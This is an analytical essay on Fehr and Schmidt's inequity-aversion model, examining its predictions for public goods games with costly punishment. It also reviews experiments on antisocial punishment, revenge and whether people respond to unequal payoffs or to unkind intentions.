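They call these people "conditionally cooperative enforcers". An enforcer must have a + β of at least 1, so that he is content to contribute when everyone else does. He must also mind being behind enough to pay for punishing a free rider. If the group has n′ enforcers, this second requirement is

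c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)].

An example with four players, a = 0.4 and c = 0.2 shows where the condition comes from. Each player starts with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps all his tokens, he earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each. Suppose only one of the contributors might punish him. The table gives the payoffs for three of her options, and her utility from each if her α is 1 or 4.

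| What she does | Her payoff | Free rider's payoff | Payoff of each other contributor | Her utility if α = 1 | Her utility if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 44 | 24 | **17.3** | −2.7 |
| Takes 25 from the free rider | 19 | 19 | 24 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Takes 30 from the free rider and 10 from each other contributor | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14.0 | **14.0** |

With α = 1, she does best to leave the free rider alone. He knows this, so her threat doesn't deter him. With α = 4, she would rather pay 5 tokens to bring him down to her level than let him stay 20 ahead. Her threat is credible because she would want to carry it out even though no later round could benefit her. A selfish player who foresees this contributes, since he then earns 32 instead of 19. In this example, a lone enforcer punishes only if her α is above 1.5.

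Two people with α = 1 and β = 0.6 can punish a free rider together, although neither would do so alone. Each has to take only 11.1 tokens from the free rider, at a cost of 2.2 tokens. If one of them leaves the punishment to the other, she stays further behind the free rider and also feels guilty towards the other punisher, who has paid. Her utility is 21.0 if she punishes and 20.6 if she doesn't. In the formula, the highest cost they would accept per token taken away rises from 0.167 for one such person to 0.227 for two, and the actual cost of 0.2 lies in between.

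When punishment is possible, α helps cooperation instead of hurting it, because an envious person can reduce a free rider's lead directly. Without punishment, she can reduce it only by contributing less herself.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the proof of Proposition 5. Fehr and Schmidt describe the strategy in the middle row, and they check only that an enforcer wouldn't want to punish the free rider less. But after paying for the punishment, a lone enforcer is 5 tokens behind each of the two contributors who didn't punish. If her α is 4, she would rather reduce their payoffs too, although they did nothing wrong. The free rider ends up with 14 instead of 19, so he is still deterred, and full contribution remains an equilibrium. But in the model a lone enforcer would punish cooperators along with the free rider, whereas in the experiment that inspired the proposition, cooperators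 mostly punished defectors.

Group size also limits what one enforcer can do. A lone enforcer will punish only if c is below 1/(n − 1), however large α is. If c is 0.2, a lone enforcer won't punish in any group of six or more. But larger groups are more likely to contain several enforcers, and Fehr and Schmidt conjecture that a moderate change in size makes little difference.

### The 2.56% and 61.1% predictions

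Fehr and Schmidt then ask how often a randomly drawn group would contain the people these results require. They use the distribution of types they had fitted to ultimatum games.

Without punishment, four players with a = 0.5 can sustain contributions only if all of them have a β above 0.5. Since 40% of people do, the chance of drawing four such players is 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. Even this overstates the chance of cooperation, because each player would also have to be confident that the other three had a β above 0.5. The model therefore predicts that almost nobody will contribute.

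Fehr and Schmidt call this consistent with the bulk of individual choices, since 73% of people gave nothing in the final rounds they surveyed, and suggest that randomness may explain much of the rest. Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objects that 73% is far from nearly 100%. He is right about the gap, but a model of purely selfish players, which predicts 100%, does no better. Inequity aversion adds a reason why people who care about fairness might still give nothing.

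With punishment, a = 0.4 and c = 0.2, a group of four qualifies if it has at least one person with α = 4, or at least two with α = 1, provided that these people also have β = 0.6. A group fails if all four members have an α of 0 or 0.5, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 12.96%. It also fails if exactly one member has α = 1 and the other three have 0 or 0.5, which has a probability of 4 × 0.3 × 0.6³, or 25.92%. The share of groups that qualify is what remains:

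1 − 0.6⁴ − 4(0.3)(0.6³) = 61.12%.

If all of these groups cooperated fully and no others did, about 61% of people would contribute everything. Fehr and Schmidt compare this with a figure of roughly 80% from an experiment in Fehr and Gächter (1999), *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, 82.5% of people contributed their whole endowment in the last round. There were only ten such groups, too few to show a real difference between 61% and 80%. The difference between the games with and without punishment is much larger, and the model correctly predicts its direction with a single set of preferences.

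How impressive the 61.1% is depends on the assumption that everyone with α = 1 or α = 4 has β = 0.6. The model requires β to be no greater than α, so the 40% of people with β = 0.6 must be the same 40% who have an α of 1 or 4. In the appendix, Fehr and Schmidt nevertheless present this perfect match as a simplification that is "clearly not fully realistic", and Shaked accuses them of adding it to fit the result. The assumption that needs defending is the restriction on β. If α and β were unrelated, only about 24% of groups would qualify.

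The value of β is a more serious weakness. With a = 0.4, an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6, and Fehr and Schmidt assigned exactly 0.6 to 40% of people. The ultimatum data show only that these people have a β of at least 0.5. Had Fehr and Schmidt chosen 0.55, Proposition 5 would not have applied to any group. In their 2005 reply, they describe 0.6 as "just sufficient, but very tight". They also say that any value up to 0.83 would have worked in the other games, and that 0.6 seemed more plausible to them than 0.8. This is a reasonable defence of the number, but they already had the punishment data when they chose it, so the 61.1% is not an independent prediction.

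Shaked also observes that Proposition 5 assumes everyone except the enforcers is completely selfish, while 30% of the assumed population has α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Only 24% of groups would contain no such person. The proposition looks easy to extend to these people, because they have at least as much reason as a selfish person to contribute and avoid punishment.

The cost of 0.2 is also an approximation. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings, and points became more expensive as a player assigned more of them to the same person. A free rider with 44 tokens would lose 4.4 per point. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, but the third cost 2. At these prices, a lone enforcer with α = 4 would stop after two points, leaving the free rider with 35.2 tokens, more than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. This wouldn't deter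 him, although her group is included in the 61.1% as one that cooperates. Two people with α = 1 would be exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

### Choosing among the equilibria

In a group that qualifies, full contribution is only one of many equilibria. The enforcers could equally well uphold a standard of 10 tokens, 3, or zero. If everyone expects a standard of 3, nobody gains by giving more, and the enforcers punish anyone who gives less. The 61.1% figure is the share of groups that could cooperate, and predicting how many will cooperate also requires specifying which equilibrium they will choose.

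Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution because it treats everyone alike and is the only equilibrium with equal contributions that gives the group the highest total payoff. They regard it as a natural focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to choose it without discussing it.

That is plausible for four strangers with identical endowments, but less convincing when people differ. Fehr and Schmidt expect cooperation to be harder if the public good is worth more to some members than to others, because members then end up unequal when everyone contributes fully. They predict that if the differences are large enough, a group can't sustain cooperation even with punishment. Along an irrigation canal, where farms differ in size and some get their water before others, it may not be obvious what each farmer's full contribution would be.

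The focal-point argument also doesn't easily explain Fehr and Gächter's own results. In another version of the experiment, they reshuffled the groups after every round, and people contributed less than in the fixed groups. When Binmore and Shaked raised this, Fehr and Schmidt answered that lower contributions are also consistent with the model, because its equilibria range from zero to the whole endowment. That is true, but it weakens the test, since hardly any level of contribution could count against the model. And if full contribution were focal only because it is equal and efficient, it should be just as focal in the reshuffled groups, where the payoffs were the same.

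Fehr and Gächter's more practical explanation is that people who stay together can gradually settle on a common standard. Inequity aversion may then help them enforce it, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model can't explain how behaviour changes from one round to the next.

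## What experiments on costly punishment have found

Fehr and Schmidt's result on enforcers is based on an experiment that Fehr and Gächter ran at the University of Zurich in early 1996 and published in 2000. The participants were 112 students from subjects other than economics. They played the public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal return of 0.4. Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and the order varied between sessions.

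In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten points. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings by 10%. The price per point rose as a player gave more points to the same person, so five points cost the giver 9 tokens and ten cost 30. The instructions described this neutrally as "assigning points", never as punishment.

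Some groups of four stayed together for all ten rounds. In other sessions a computer drew new groups from the 24 people in the room before every round. The table gives the average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| | Fixed groups, all rounds | Fixed groups, last round | Changing groups, all rounds | Changing groups, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
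| With punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

In one fixed group, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. In the groups whose members changed, contributions also rose when players could punish each other, but players did not settle on a common amount. In the last round, only 14% of players chose the most common contribution, 15 tokens.

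Six of the fixed groups played without punishment first, and by round 10 their contributions had fallen a long way. In round 11, when punishment became possible, all six contributed more than they had in round 1. Nobody had yet punished anyone, so the players must have expected that some of the others would punish.

Players were right to expect punishment for giving less than others. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the other three received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that round's earnings. Each additional token below the others' average brought roughly 0.4 more points in fixed groups and 0.24 more in changing ones. Punishment also tended to raise contributions. In the fixed groups, players who had held tokens back received points in 125 cases, and in 89% of those cases they gave more in the next round.

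### Punishing people one will not meet again

A selfish person in a fixed group might have a good reason to punish a free rider. If the free rider gives more next time, everyone in the group earns more, including the punisher. Changing the groups was meant to remove that reason, because a reformed free rider then mostly benefits other people.

When the groups changed every round, a player had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of meeting the same three people again in the next round, but about a 36% chance of meeting at least one of them. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two more sessions, described in the 1999 version of their paper, in which nobody met the same person twice. Contributions were slightly lower than in the ordinary changing groups, but the difference could have been due to chance, and free riders were punished about as much. Some players punished even in the final round, when they could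 no longer benefit from anything the others did.

This last observation is the most direct evidence against self-interest. The behavior is usually called strong reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt use the term for people who return kindness and hostility even when they expect no material gain, unlike weak reciprocity, which benefits the person in the long run.

Later experiments supported the finding. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 follow-up, cooperation among strangers in changing groups again flourished when they could punish each other and otherwise broke down. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* compares their data with an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, in which people punished about as much even when others couldn't immediately observe it and free riders therefore couldn't learn from it before the next round.

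These experiments do not rule out habit as an explanation. People used to dealing with the same neighbors and colleagues every day may punish a stranger in a laboratory without realizing that they gain nothing by it. But selfish players who make no mistakes would not punish there, so the prediction that nobody will punish is wrong whether or not habit is the cause.

### Punishment of people who contribute

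In Zurich, people who gave more than average also received some punishment points, though far fewer than free riders did. A questionnaire after the experiment suggested several reasons. Some players made mistakes, and some who gave nearly everything thought even above-average contributions were too low. Others wanted to earn more than the rest of the group. Free riders sometimes punished contributors because they expected contributors to punish them or assumed contributors had done so in the previous round.

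This complication mattered more than it first seemed, as researchers found when they ran the game elsewhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated it with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. The groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and the return from the fund was 0.4, as in Zurich. The price of punishment was simpler, since each token a player spent took 3 from someone else.

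In "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat, and in some cities players punished generous contributors as harshly as they punished free riders. Punishment of free riders varied much less between cities. Most earlier research on punishment had used students from places where antisocial punishment happened to be rare.

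Without punishment, average contributions ranged from about 25% of the endowment (4.9 tokens) in the least cooperative city to about 58% (11.5 tokens) in the most cooperative. With punishment, they ranged from 29% to 90%. Allowing punishment therefore led students in some cities to cooperate almost fully but had almost no effect in others.

Herrmann and colleagues also measured how much low contributors increased their contributions for each punishment point they received. The increase was smaller in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.87. This makes sense, because a free rider has little reason to contribute more if contributors get punished as well.

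Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weaker rule of law and weaker norms of civic cooperation. With only 16 groups of students, it is hard to tell whether these conditions cause antisocial punishment or merely accompany it. Antisocial punishment is also linked to low cooperation, but either could lead to the other. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, a 2024 study, varied the share of cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma and found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high. If that result carries over to groups, the pattern across cities probably arises because antisocial punishment discourages contributions, not because low cooperation provokes it.

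The effect of punishment also depends on how the public good works. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran experiments in southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. In the standard game, antisocial punishment again damaged cooperation. In a second game, the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone received. People punished less in this game, and the possibility of punishment substantially raised both contributions and earnings. Players gain nothing by contributing more than the minimum in such a game, so the group has a clearer common interest in getting its lowest contributor to give more.

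### Revenge

Revenge explains some of the antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment people received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they gave in the next, even after controlling for everyone's contributions. The effect was clear in seven of the 16 cities and weaker or uncertain in most of the others.

The players in these experiments never learned who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess. In a 2008 experiment, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. About a quarter of punishments led to retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and these groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

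That result matters for how far the Zurich findings extend. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, reports that most studies in which the option to punish increased cooperation gave the targets no way to retaliate. Outside the laboratory, people who are punished often know who punished them and live near that person. The review also describes signs of publication bias toward positive results in a meta-analysis covering 18 societies.

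### Whether groups end up richer

Higher contributions don't necessarily make a group better off, because the punisher pays to reduce the target's earnings, and nobody receives the money either of them loses.

In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Groups with fixed membership earned more with punishment from round 4 onwards, but groups whose members changed did so only in the last two rounds. In the final round, fixed groups earned about 20% more with punishment than without it. With the same contributions and no actual punishing, they would have earned 41% more, so the cost of punishment still took away about half of the gain after nine rounds.

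Other experiments found that punishment left earnings unchanged or reduced them. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2008) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an option to punish. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most punished least. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton, also in 2008, argued that such games were too short. They compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50, and in the longer games, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. Once the threat of punishment was established, people seldom had to carry it out.

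The two results are compatible if most of the cost comes early and most of the benefit comes late. But the two games differed in many other ways, and researchers who vary one feature at a time can't easily tell which of those differences mattered.

### One experiment with 360 conditions

Alsobay and colleagues designed their 2025 experiment to deal with this problem. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The experiment varied 14 features, including the price of punishment and whether players could chat, reward one another, see one another's earnings or contribute only part of their endowment. In some games the endowment started in the common fund and players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep.

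The study used 360 conditions drawn from the possible combinations, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. It ran the first 320 once each, to cover as many combinations as possible. It ran the other 40 between 8 and 12 times each, to check whether patterns from the first 320 would hold in new games.

Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first wave and from 74% to 82% in the second. The increase was much larger in Zurich, where contributions rose from 37% to 85% in fixed groups and from 19% to 58% in changing ones. One likely reason is that people in the new experiment already contributed a great deal without punishment, which left less room for an increase.

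Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across these different games on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the first wave, punishment reduced the average from 0.71 to 0.63. Contributions of 80% would have put groups at around 0.8 if punishment had cost nothing, so the losses from punishment exceeded the gains from higher contributions. In the second wave, the average fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which might be due to chance.

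Punishment's effect on earnings differed widely between games. In the first wave, it raised earnings on this scale by 43% in one cluster of similar conditions, from 0.56 to 0.80, and lowered them by 44% in another, from 0.78 to 0.44. In the second wave, the largest gain was 29% and the largest loss was again 44%.

These figures are the best and worst of 20 estimates in each wave, and the extremes of noisy estimates usually exaggerate the true range. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between conditions account for only about a third of the variation, and chance for the rest. Still, the differences were systematic enough that a regression model fitted to the first wave explained about half of the variation in the second. The average of 53 academics' predictions was barely better than guessing the same number for every game. None of the 553 people who made predictions, including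 500 members of the public, did better than the model.

To find out which features the model relied on, Alsobay and colleagues scrambled one feature's values at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat increased the error by 60%, more than three times as much as any other feature. Whether the endowment started in the fund had the second-largest effect (18%). The number of rounds also mattered (11.5%), as did whether players had to contribute all or nothing, whether they could see one another's earnings and whether they could give rewards (4.6%). How much damage a punisher could do per coin spent had the smallest effect of any feature, close to zero, although many earlier studies had concentrated on it.

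Letting players chat nearly always made punishment more beneficial, while the effect of most other features depended on the rest of the game. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only when players could communicate, and this benefit was smaller when they could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that groups use chat to agree on how much everyone should contribute, and rarely need to punish once they have this norm. Without communication, extra rounds may just give players more opportunities to hurt one another.

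This seems to conflict with the experiments in which groups did better over time without talking. The Zurich groups communicated only through contributions and points, and those with fixed membership were ahead within four rounds. But those groups were small, their members could contribute any amount, and contributions started low. Alsobay and colleagues estimated an average over games with as many as 20 players, and many of their groups were already cooperating well before punishment played a part. The older experiments show that silent groups can learn to use punishment profitably, but it would be unwise to count on this in an unfamiliar setting.

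### How well inequity aversion fits

Inequity aversion predicts the central finding, in Zurich and in most later experiments, that people punish free riders more the less they give. Before any punishment, a free rider's earnings exceed a contributor's by exactly the difference in what they gave, so people who dislike being behind should punish the lowest contributors most. Pure altruism can't explain this pattern, since altruists don't want to reduce anyone's earnings.

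Antisocial punishment is much harder for the model to explain. Someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher earned no more in that round, so the punisher has no reason to envy them. The model can explain the punishment only if a free rider expects to lose so much of his earnings to punishment that he will finish behind the contributors, in which case he could reduce their earnings for that reason. This would explain some of the free riders who punished first in Zurich, but not revenge for the previous round, because in the model each round's comparison starts afresh. Players might instead compare total earnings since the start of the session. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't specify the period over which people compare themselves, so whoever applies it to a longer game has to choose one.

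Another possible repair, letting β be negative for people who enjoy being ahead, doesn't do much to explain the experiment in 16 cities. Fehr and Schmidt left these people out of their model. Suppose a player is ahead of all three others and pays 1 token to take 3 from one of them. His lead over that person grows by 2, but his lead over each of the other two shrinks by 1. His total lead is unchanged, so in the linear model he only loses the token he paid, however much he enjoys being ahead.

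The same arithmetic limits the punishment of free riders. A lone contributor who pays 1 token to take 3 from a free rider comes 2 closer to him, but falls 1 behind each of the two contributors who didn't pay. Punishing is worthwhile for her only if others help. With the types that Fehr and Schmidt assume, only about 20% of groups of four would contain enough enforcers at this price, compared with the 61% they calculated for a price of 0.2. Yet students in the most cooperative city contributed 90% of their endowment on average. The assumed mix of types may be wrong for those students. But the model also implies that the price of punishment should matter a great deal, and in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues it barely helped predict how well groups would do. This evidence is only suggestive, because they measured earnings and not contributions.

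Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers both contribute willingly and punish, and the 61% depends on the same people having both traits. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first sorted people by whether they tended to match others' contributions or to free ride, then found that the free riders also punished. A high α and a low β in the formula would describe such people, but they don't fit the assumption that the most envious people are also the most guilt-prone.

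The features that mattered most in Alsobay and colleagues' study are also hard to explain with a model in which people care only about payoffs, because neither chatting nor starting with the endowment already in the fund changes any payoffs. In such a model, a group of enforcers can sustain many different levels of contribution, so these features can matter only by helping to determine which level the group chooses. On that reading, inequity aversion explains why punishment is credible, while talk and defaults help to determine what people punish one another for.

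*Punishment* cites an experiment by Nikiforakis in which people were less likely to cooperate after being punished if they had seen the other players' earnings instead of their contributions. Envy of earnings alone doesn't explain this difference, because players who know the contributions and the rules can work out what everyone earned from the fund. Whether punishers react to earnings or to what the free rider did is a separate question, which experiments that distinguish payoffs from intentions address more directly.

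### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), accepts that people punish in these experiments but doubts that such punishment is how they sustain cooperation elsewhere. He separates two claims. The narrow claim is that the experiments measure a real psychological tendency that would be difficult to observe in everyday life. The wide claim is that they reproduce the mechanism that makes people cooperate outside the laboratory. Supporters of strong reciprocity often move from the narrow claim to the wide one, but Guala thinks only the narrow claim has good evidence.

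He looked for the mechanism in work by anthropologists and historians. He found no evidence that people in the small egalitarian societies anthropologists have studied enforce cooperation through costly punishment of the laboratory kind. Historians describe communities that solved social dilemmas with institutions, which coordinated punishment, made it cheaper, and gave people reason to expect that they would deal with each other again. Farmers who used the canals around Valencia, for example, hired guards and set fines rather than individually paying to damage a thief's crop.

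Fehr and Gächter had offered two examples of their own. During the British miners' strike of 1984, mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate strikebreakers and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. This was punishment without a court, but a whole community shared the work, and excluding someone from a choir is a small burden on each of the other singers. The case is therefore closer to Guala's account than to experiments in which a player gives up her own earnings while others watch. Their other example is the fuel shortage of 1979, when American drivers got into fistfights with people who cut into queues at petrol stations, and one driver was shot dead. This punishment was uncoordinated and costly, and the violence suggests why a community might prefer to have guards.

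A stronger reply is that effective punishment should be rare, because free riders who believe the threat contribute, and nobody has to carry it out. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which people could choose between a group with punishment and a group without it. Eventually everyone preferred the group with punishment, which moved towards full cooperation without anyone actually being punished. An anthropologist who visited only at the end would have seen the cooperation but not the threat of punishment that supported it.

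This shows that Guala can't infer much from the absence of punishment in a group where everybody cooperates. The argument is less persuasive for communities where people do break the rules. If individual Valencian farmers had regularly punished water thieves at their own expense, the long record of disputes along the canals should show some trace of it. Also, if people who make this argument count both frequent and rare punishment as evidence for the theory, observing a community can't test it. A better test would be to see what people do when somebody new arrives and breaks the rules, or when the guards stop working.

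Guala's objection is compatible with inequity aversion as a description of what people want. Farmers who resent a neighbor for stealing water may be more willing to report him or pay for a guard, even if they would never confront him alone. The laboratory game doesn't include those options, so its results don't show how far resentment would lead people to build institutions rather than confront offenders themselves.

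## Whether people respond to unequal payoffs or to unkind intentions

A free rider in a public goods game earns more than the contributors and also takes advantage of them. Contributors who punish him may dislike the gap in earnings, or they may be retaliating for how he treated them. The experiments in Zurich and elsewhere can't easily separate these motives, because free riding produces both the gap and the bad treatment.

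Returning someone's kindness or harm for its own sake, even with nothing to gain, would be strong reciprocity, as described earlier. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2005) quotes Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that a proper object of gratitude or resentment must have caused pleasure or pain, be able to feel them, and have acted intentionally. A coin toss that leaves someone poor meets only the first condition. Inequity aversion doesn't require any of these conditions, because its formula includes only payoffs.

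### One game, two predictions

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 1.5 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.75 and the cooperator gets 0.75. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will cooperate, either because player 1 has decided to or because the experimenter has removed player 1's option to defect.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the reason makes no difference. Player 2 cooperates in both cases if her β is at least 0.25.

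Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, developed a model in which the reason matters, because a player's kindness depends on what else he could have done. If player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate, he can give her either 1.5 or 0.75. Rabin treats the midpoint, 1.125, as the fair amount and divides the distance from it by the whole range. Cooperating therefore has a kindness of (1.5 − 1.125)/0.75 = 0.5, and defecting has a kindness of −0.5. A player's utility is

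own money + (the other's kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

If player 1 chose to cooperate, player 2's utility is 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 from cooperating and 1.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2 from defecting, so she cooperates. If he had no choice, his kindness is zero and her utility depends only on the money she receives, so she defects. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since each player then sees the other as unkind.

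Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith made a similar comparison in an experiment. According to Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey, two thirds of second movers were kind to a first mover who had chosen a kind action, but only one third were kind when the first mover had no alternative. Inequity aversion predicts no difference, and Rabin's model predicts that nobody would reward a forced action. The result suggests that people respond to both payoffs and intentions.

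Rabin's model also makes predictions that depend on the unit of money, though people's choices shouldn't. When payoffs are in dollars, player 2 gains 0.25 by defecting on a willing cooperator and loses 0.5 in the kindness term, so she cooperates. When the same payoffs are in cents, she gains 25 and still loses only 0.5, so she defects. The model does imply that fairness matters less as the stakes rise, which fits the evidence on ultimatum games with large stakes better than Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula does.

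### Models for longer games and larger groups

Rabin defined his model only for two-player matrix games. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt gave this as a reason for not modelling intentions explicitly, since they wanted to analyze markets and groups.

Rabin's model also makes wrong predictions when researchers write a game with successive moves as a table. Suppose player 2 sees player 1's choice and plans to copy it. Player 1 then knows that defecting would give each of them 1 instead of 1.5. Rabin excludes options that are worse for everyone when he calculates the fair amount, so cooperating no longer counts as kind, and player 2 has no reason to reward it. The model therefore rules out conditional cooperation as an equilibrium, though many second movers do cooperate this way. It allows second movers to plan to cooperate even after a defection, which almost nobody does.

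Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the model to games with any number of players who move in sequence. The players revise their beliefs about one another's intentions during the game and must respond optimally at every point. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also exclude an option when they measure kindness only if it is worse for everyone however the game continues. Player 1's cooperation can then count as kind, and conditional cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the model is hard to solve and often has several equilibria, some implausible. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer may make an offer he knows the responder will refuse, because each believes the other wants to hurt them.

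Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combined reciprocity with inequity aversion. In their model, people see an action as unkind if it leaves them with less than the other person. They react to it even if the other person had no choice, but more strongly if that person could have avoided it. The model fits results like McCabe's, though it is more complicated than either theory it combines.

Gary Charness and Rabin (2002) started from a different view of what people want. In the basic version of their model, people care about their own payoff, the payoff of whoever is worst off, and the group's total:

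Uᵢ = (1 − w)xᵢ + w × [v × (lowest payoff) + (1 − v) × (total payoff)].

Here w is the total weight on social concerns, and v divides that weight between the worst-off player's payoff and the total payoff. Nobody in this version would pay to make a richer person poorer. Charness and Rabin add reciprocity by giving players demerits for falling short of a shared standard of selfless behavior. Players with more demerits count for less in other players' utility, and others may even want to hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt object that this full version has too many free parameters to test, and Charness and Rabin used the basic version to analyze their experiments.

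Cox and colleagues avoid beliefs about beliefs. In the simplest form of their model, utility is one's own payoff plus θ times the other person's, where θ represents an emotional state that can be friendly or hostile. The state becomes friendlier when the other person's choice lets one secure more than some neutral amount. This model is easier to estimate, but the researcher has to decide what amount counts as neutral.

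### Unequal offers that nobody intended

To test whether intentions matter, Sally Blount (1995) told some responders in an ultimatum game that the proposer had chosen the offer, others that a random device had, and others that an uninvolved third party had. Responders accepted significantly lower offers from the random device than from the proposer. Some still refused unequal random offers, which a model based only on intentions can't explain. Responders did not accept significantly lower offers from the third party than from the proposer, even though the proposer was no more to blame for a low offer than when the device chose.

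Fehr and Schmidt point out some flaws in Blount's design. In two of the three conditions, people made decisions as both proposer and responder before learning which role they would have. In one condition, the experimenters secretly made the offers themselves and paid everyone a flat fee.

Falk, Ernst Fehr and Fischbacher avoided these problems with a game in which player A could take up to 6 units from player B or give B up to 6 units, which the experimenter tripled. B could then reward A, or pay to reduce A's income by three times the cost. Whatever amount B lost, B punished A more when A had chosen it than when a random device had, but B also punished A for some of the random losses.

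*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports a simpler experiment that doesn't involve chance. It compared ultimatum games in which the proposer had only two options, one of which was always to keep $8 and offer $2. When the alternative was an equal split, 45% of responders refused the $2, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all $10. Accepting the $2 led to the same payoffs in both games, and so did refusing it, so a model based only on payoffs must predict the same refusal rate in both.

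### When α and β can stand in for intentions

Fehr and Schmidt anticipated this kind of objection in their original paper. They leave open whether α and β are positive because people dislike inequality itself or because people infer bad intentions from actions that lead to unequal payoffs. Someone who wants to punish a greedy proposer will usually behave like someone who dislikes being behind, so α can serve as shorthand for either motive.

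Fehr and Schmidt accept that Blount's results imply a different α for random offers than for deliberate ones. But they argue that the parameters should stay the same across all games in which people choose deliberately, which are the only games they analyzed.

The two-option experiment contradicts that claim, because the proposers chose deliberately in both versions. In the model, a responder refuses $2 out of $10 only if α is above one third. To fit the results, 45% of responders would need an α that high when the proposer could have split the money equally, but only 9% when he couldn't have offered more.

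The shorthand works best when the person who gets more could easily have chosen equality, as in a standard ultimatum game. It fails when the same payoffs can result from greed, bad luck or a lack of better options. On a Valencian canal, a farmer might have too little water because a neighbor stole some or because the river was low. An α estimated from his reaction to theft may poorly predict how he would react to a drought.

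### Punishment that leaves the gap unchanged

Experimenters can also separate the motives by making punishment useless for reducing inequality. In another experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, proposers could again offer $5 or $2 out of $10. In the standard version, where a refusal left both players with nothing, 56% of responders refused the $2. In the other version, a refusal took $2 from each player, so the payoffs went from $8 and $2 to $6 and $0. The gap stayed at $6, so an inequity-averse responder had no reason to refuse, but 19% still did.

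Fehr and Schmidt conclude that about a third of the refusals (19 out of 56) reflect a pure taste for punishment. That estimate is probably too low. A refusal cost the responder $2 in both versions, but it cost the proposer $8 in the standard game and only $2 in the other. Some responders who wanted revenge may have refused only when it would cost the proposer more.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, held the victim's loss constant and varied who ended up richer. They paired 560 people online and let one player in each pair take $0.20 from the other, who started with $0.70. Theft left the victim with $0.50 and the thief with $0.30, $0.50 or $0.90, depending on the condition. Victims could then pay $0.10 to take $0.30 from the thief. Theft made punishment more likely only when it left the thief richer than the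 victim.

The title overstates what this experiment could show. The experiment divided 280 potential victims among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest desire for revenge. Bone and Raihani (2015) ran a similar game with 4,912 people and concluded that people punish both to take revenge and to make payoffs more equal. Each $0.05 that a victim spent on punishment took either $0.15 or $0.05 from the other player. When it took $0.05, both players lost the same amount, so punishment couldn't narrow the gap between them. The table shows how many people punished.

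| | Each $0.05 removes $0.15 | Each $0.05 removes $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 4% | 3% |
| Theft, victim not behind | 19% | 6% |
| Theft, victim behind | 34% | 10% |

Theft now led to more punishment even when the victim was not behind, and even when punishing couldn't reduce the gap. But when punishment could make the payoffs equal, punishers most often chose the amount that did so. When the victim was not behind, those who used the stronger punishment usually chose the harshest penalty. This increased their own lead, which looks much more like revenge than inequity aversion.

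Bone and Raihani suggest other reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. They recruited only Americans, while the earlier study also included people in India. Their victims' money also fell from $1.10 to $0.90, and dropping below a dollar may feel like a larger loss than going from $0.70 to $0.50.

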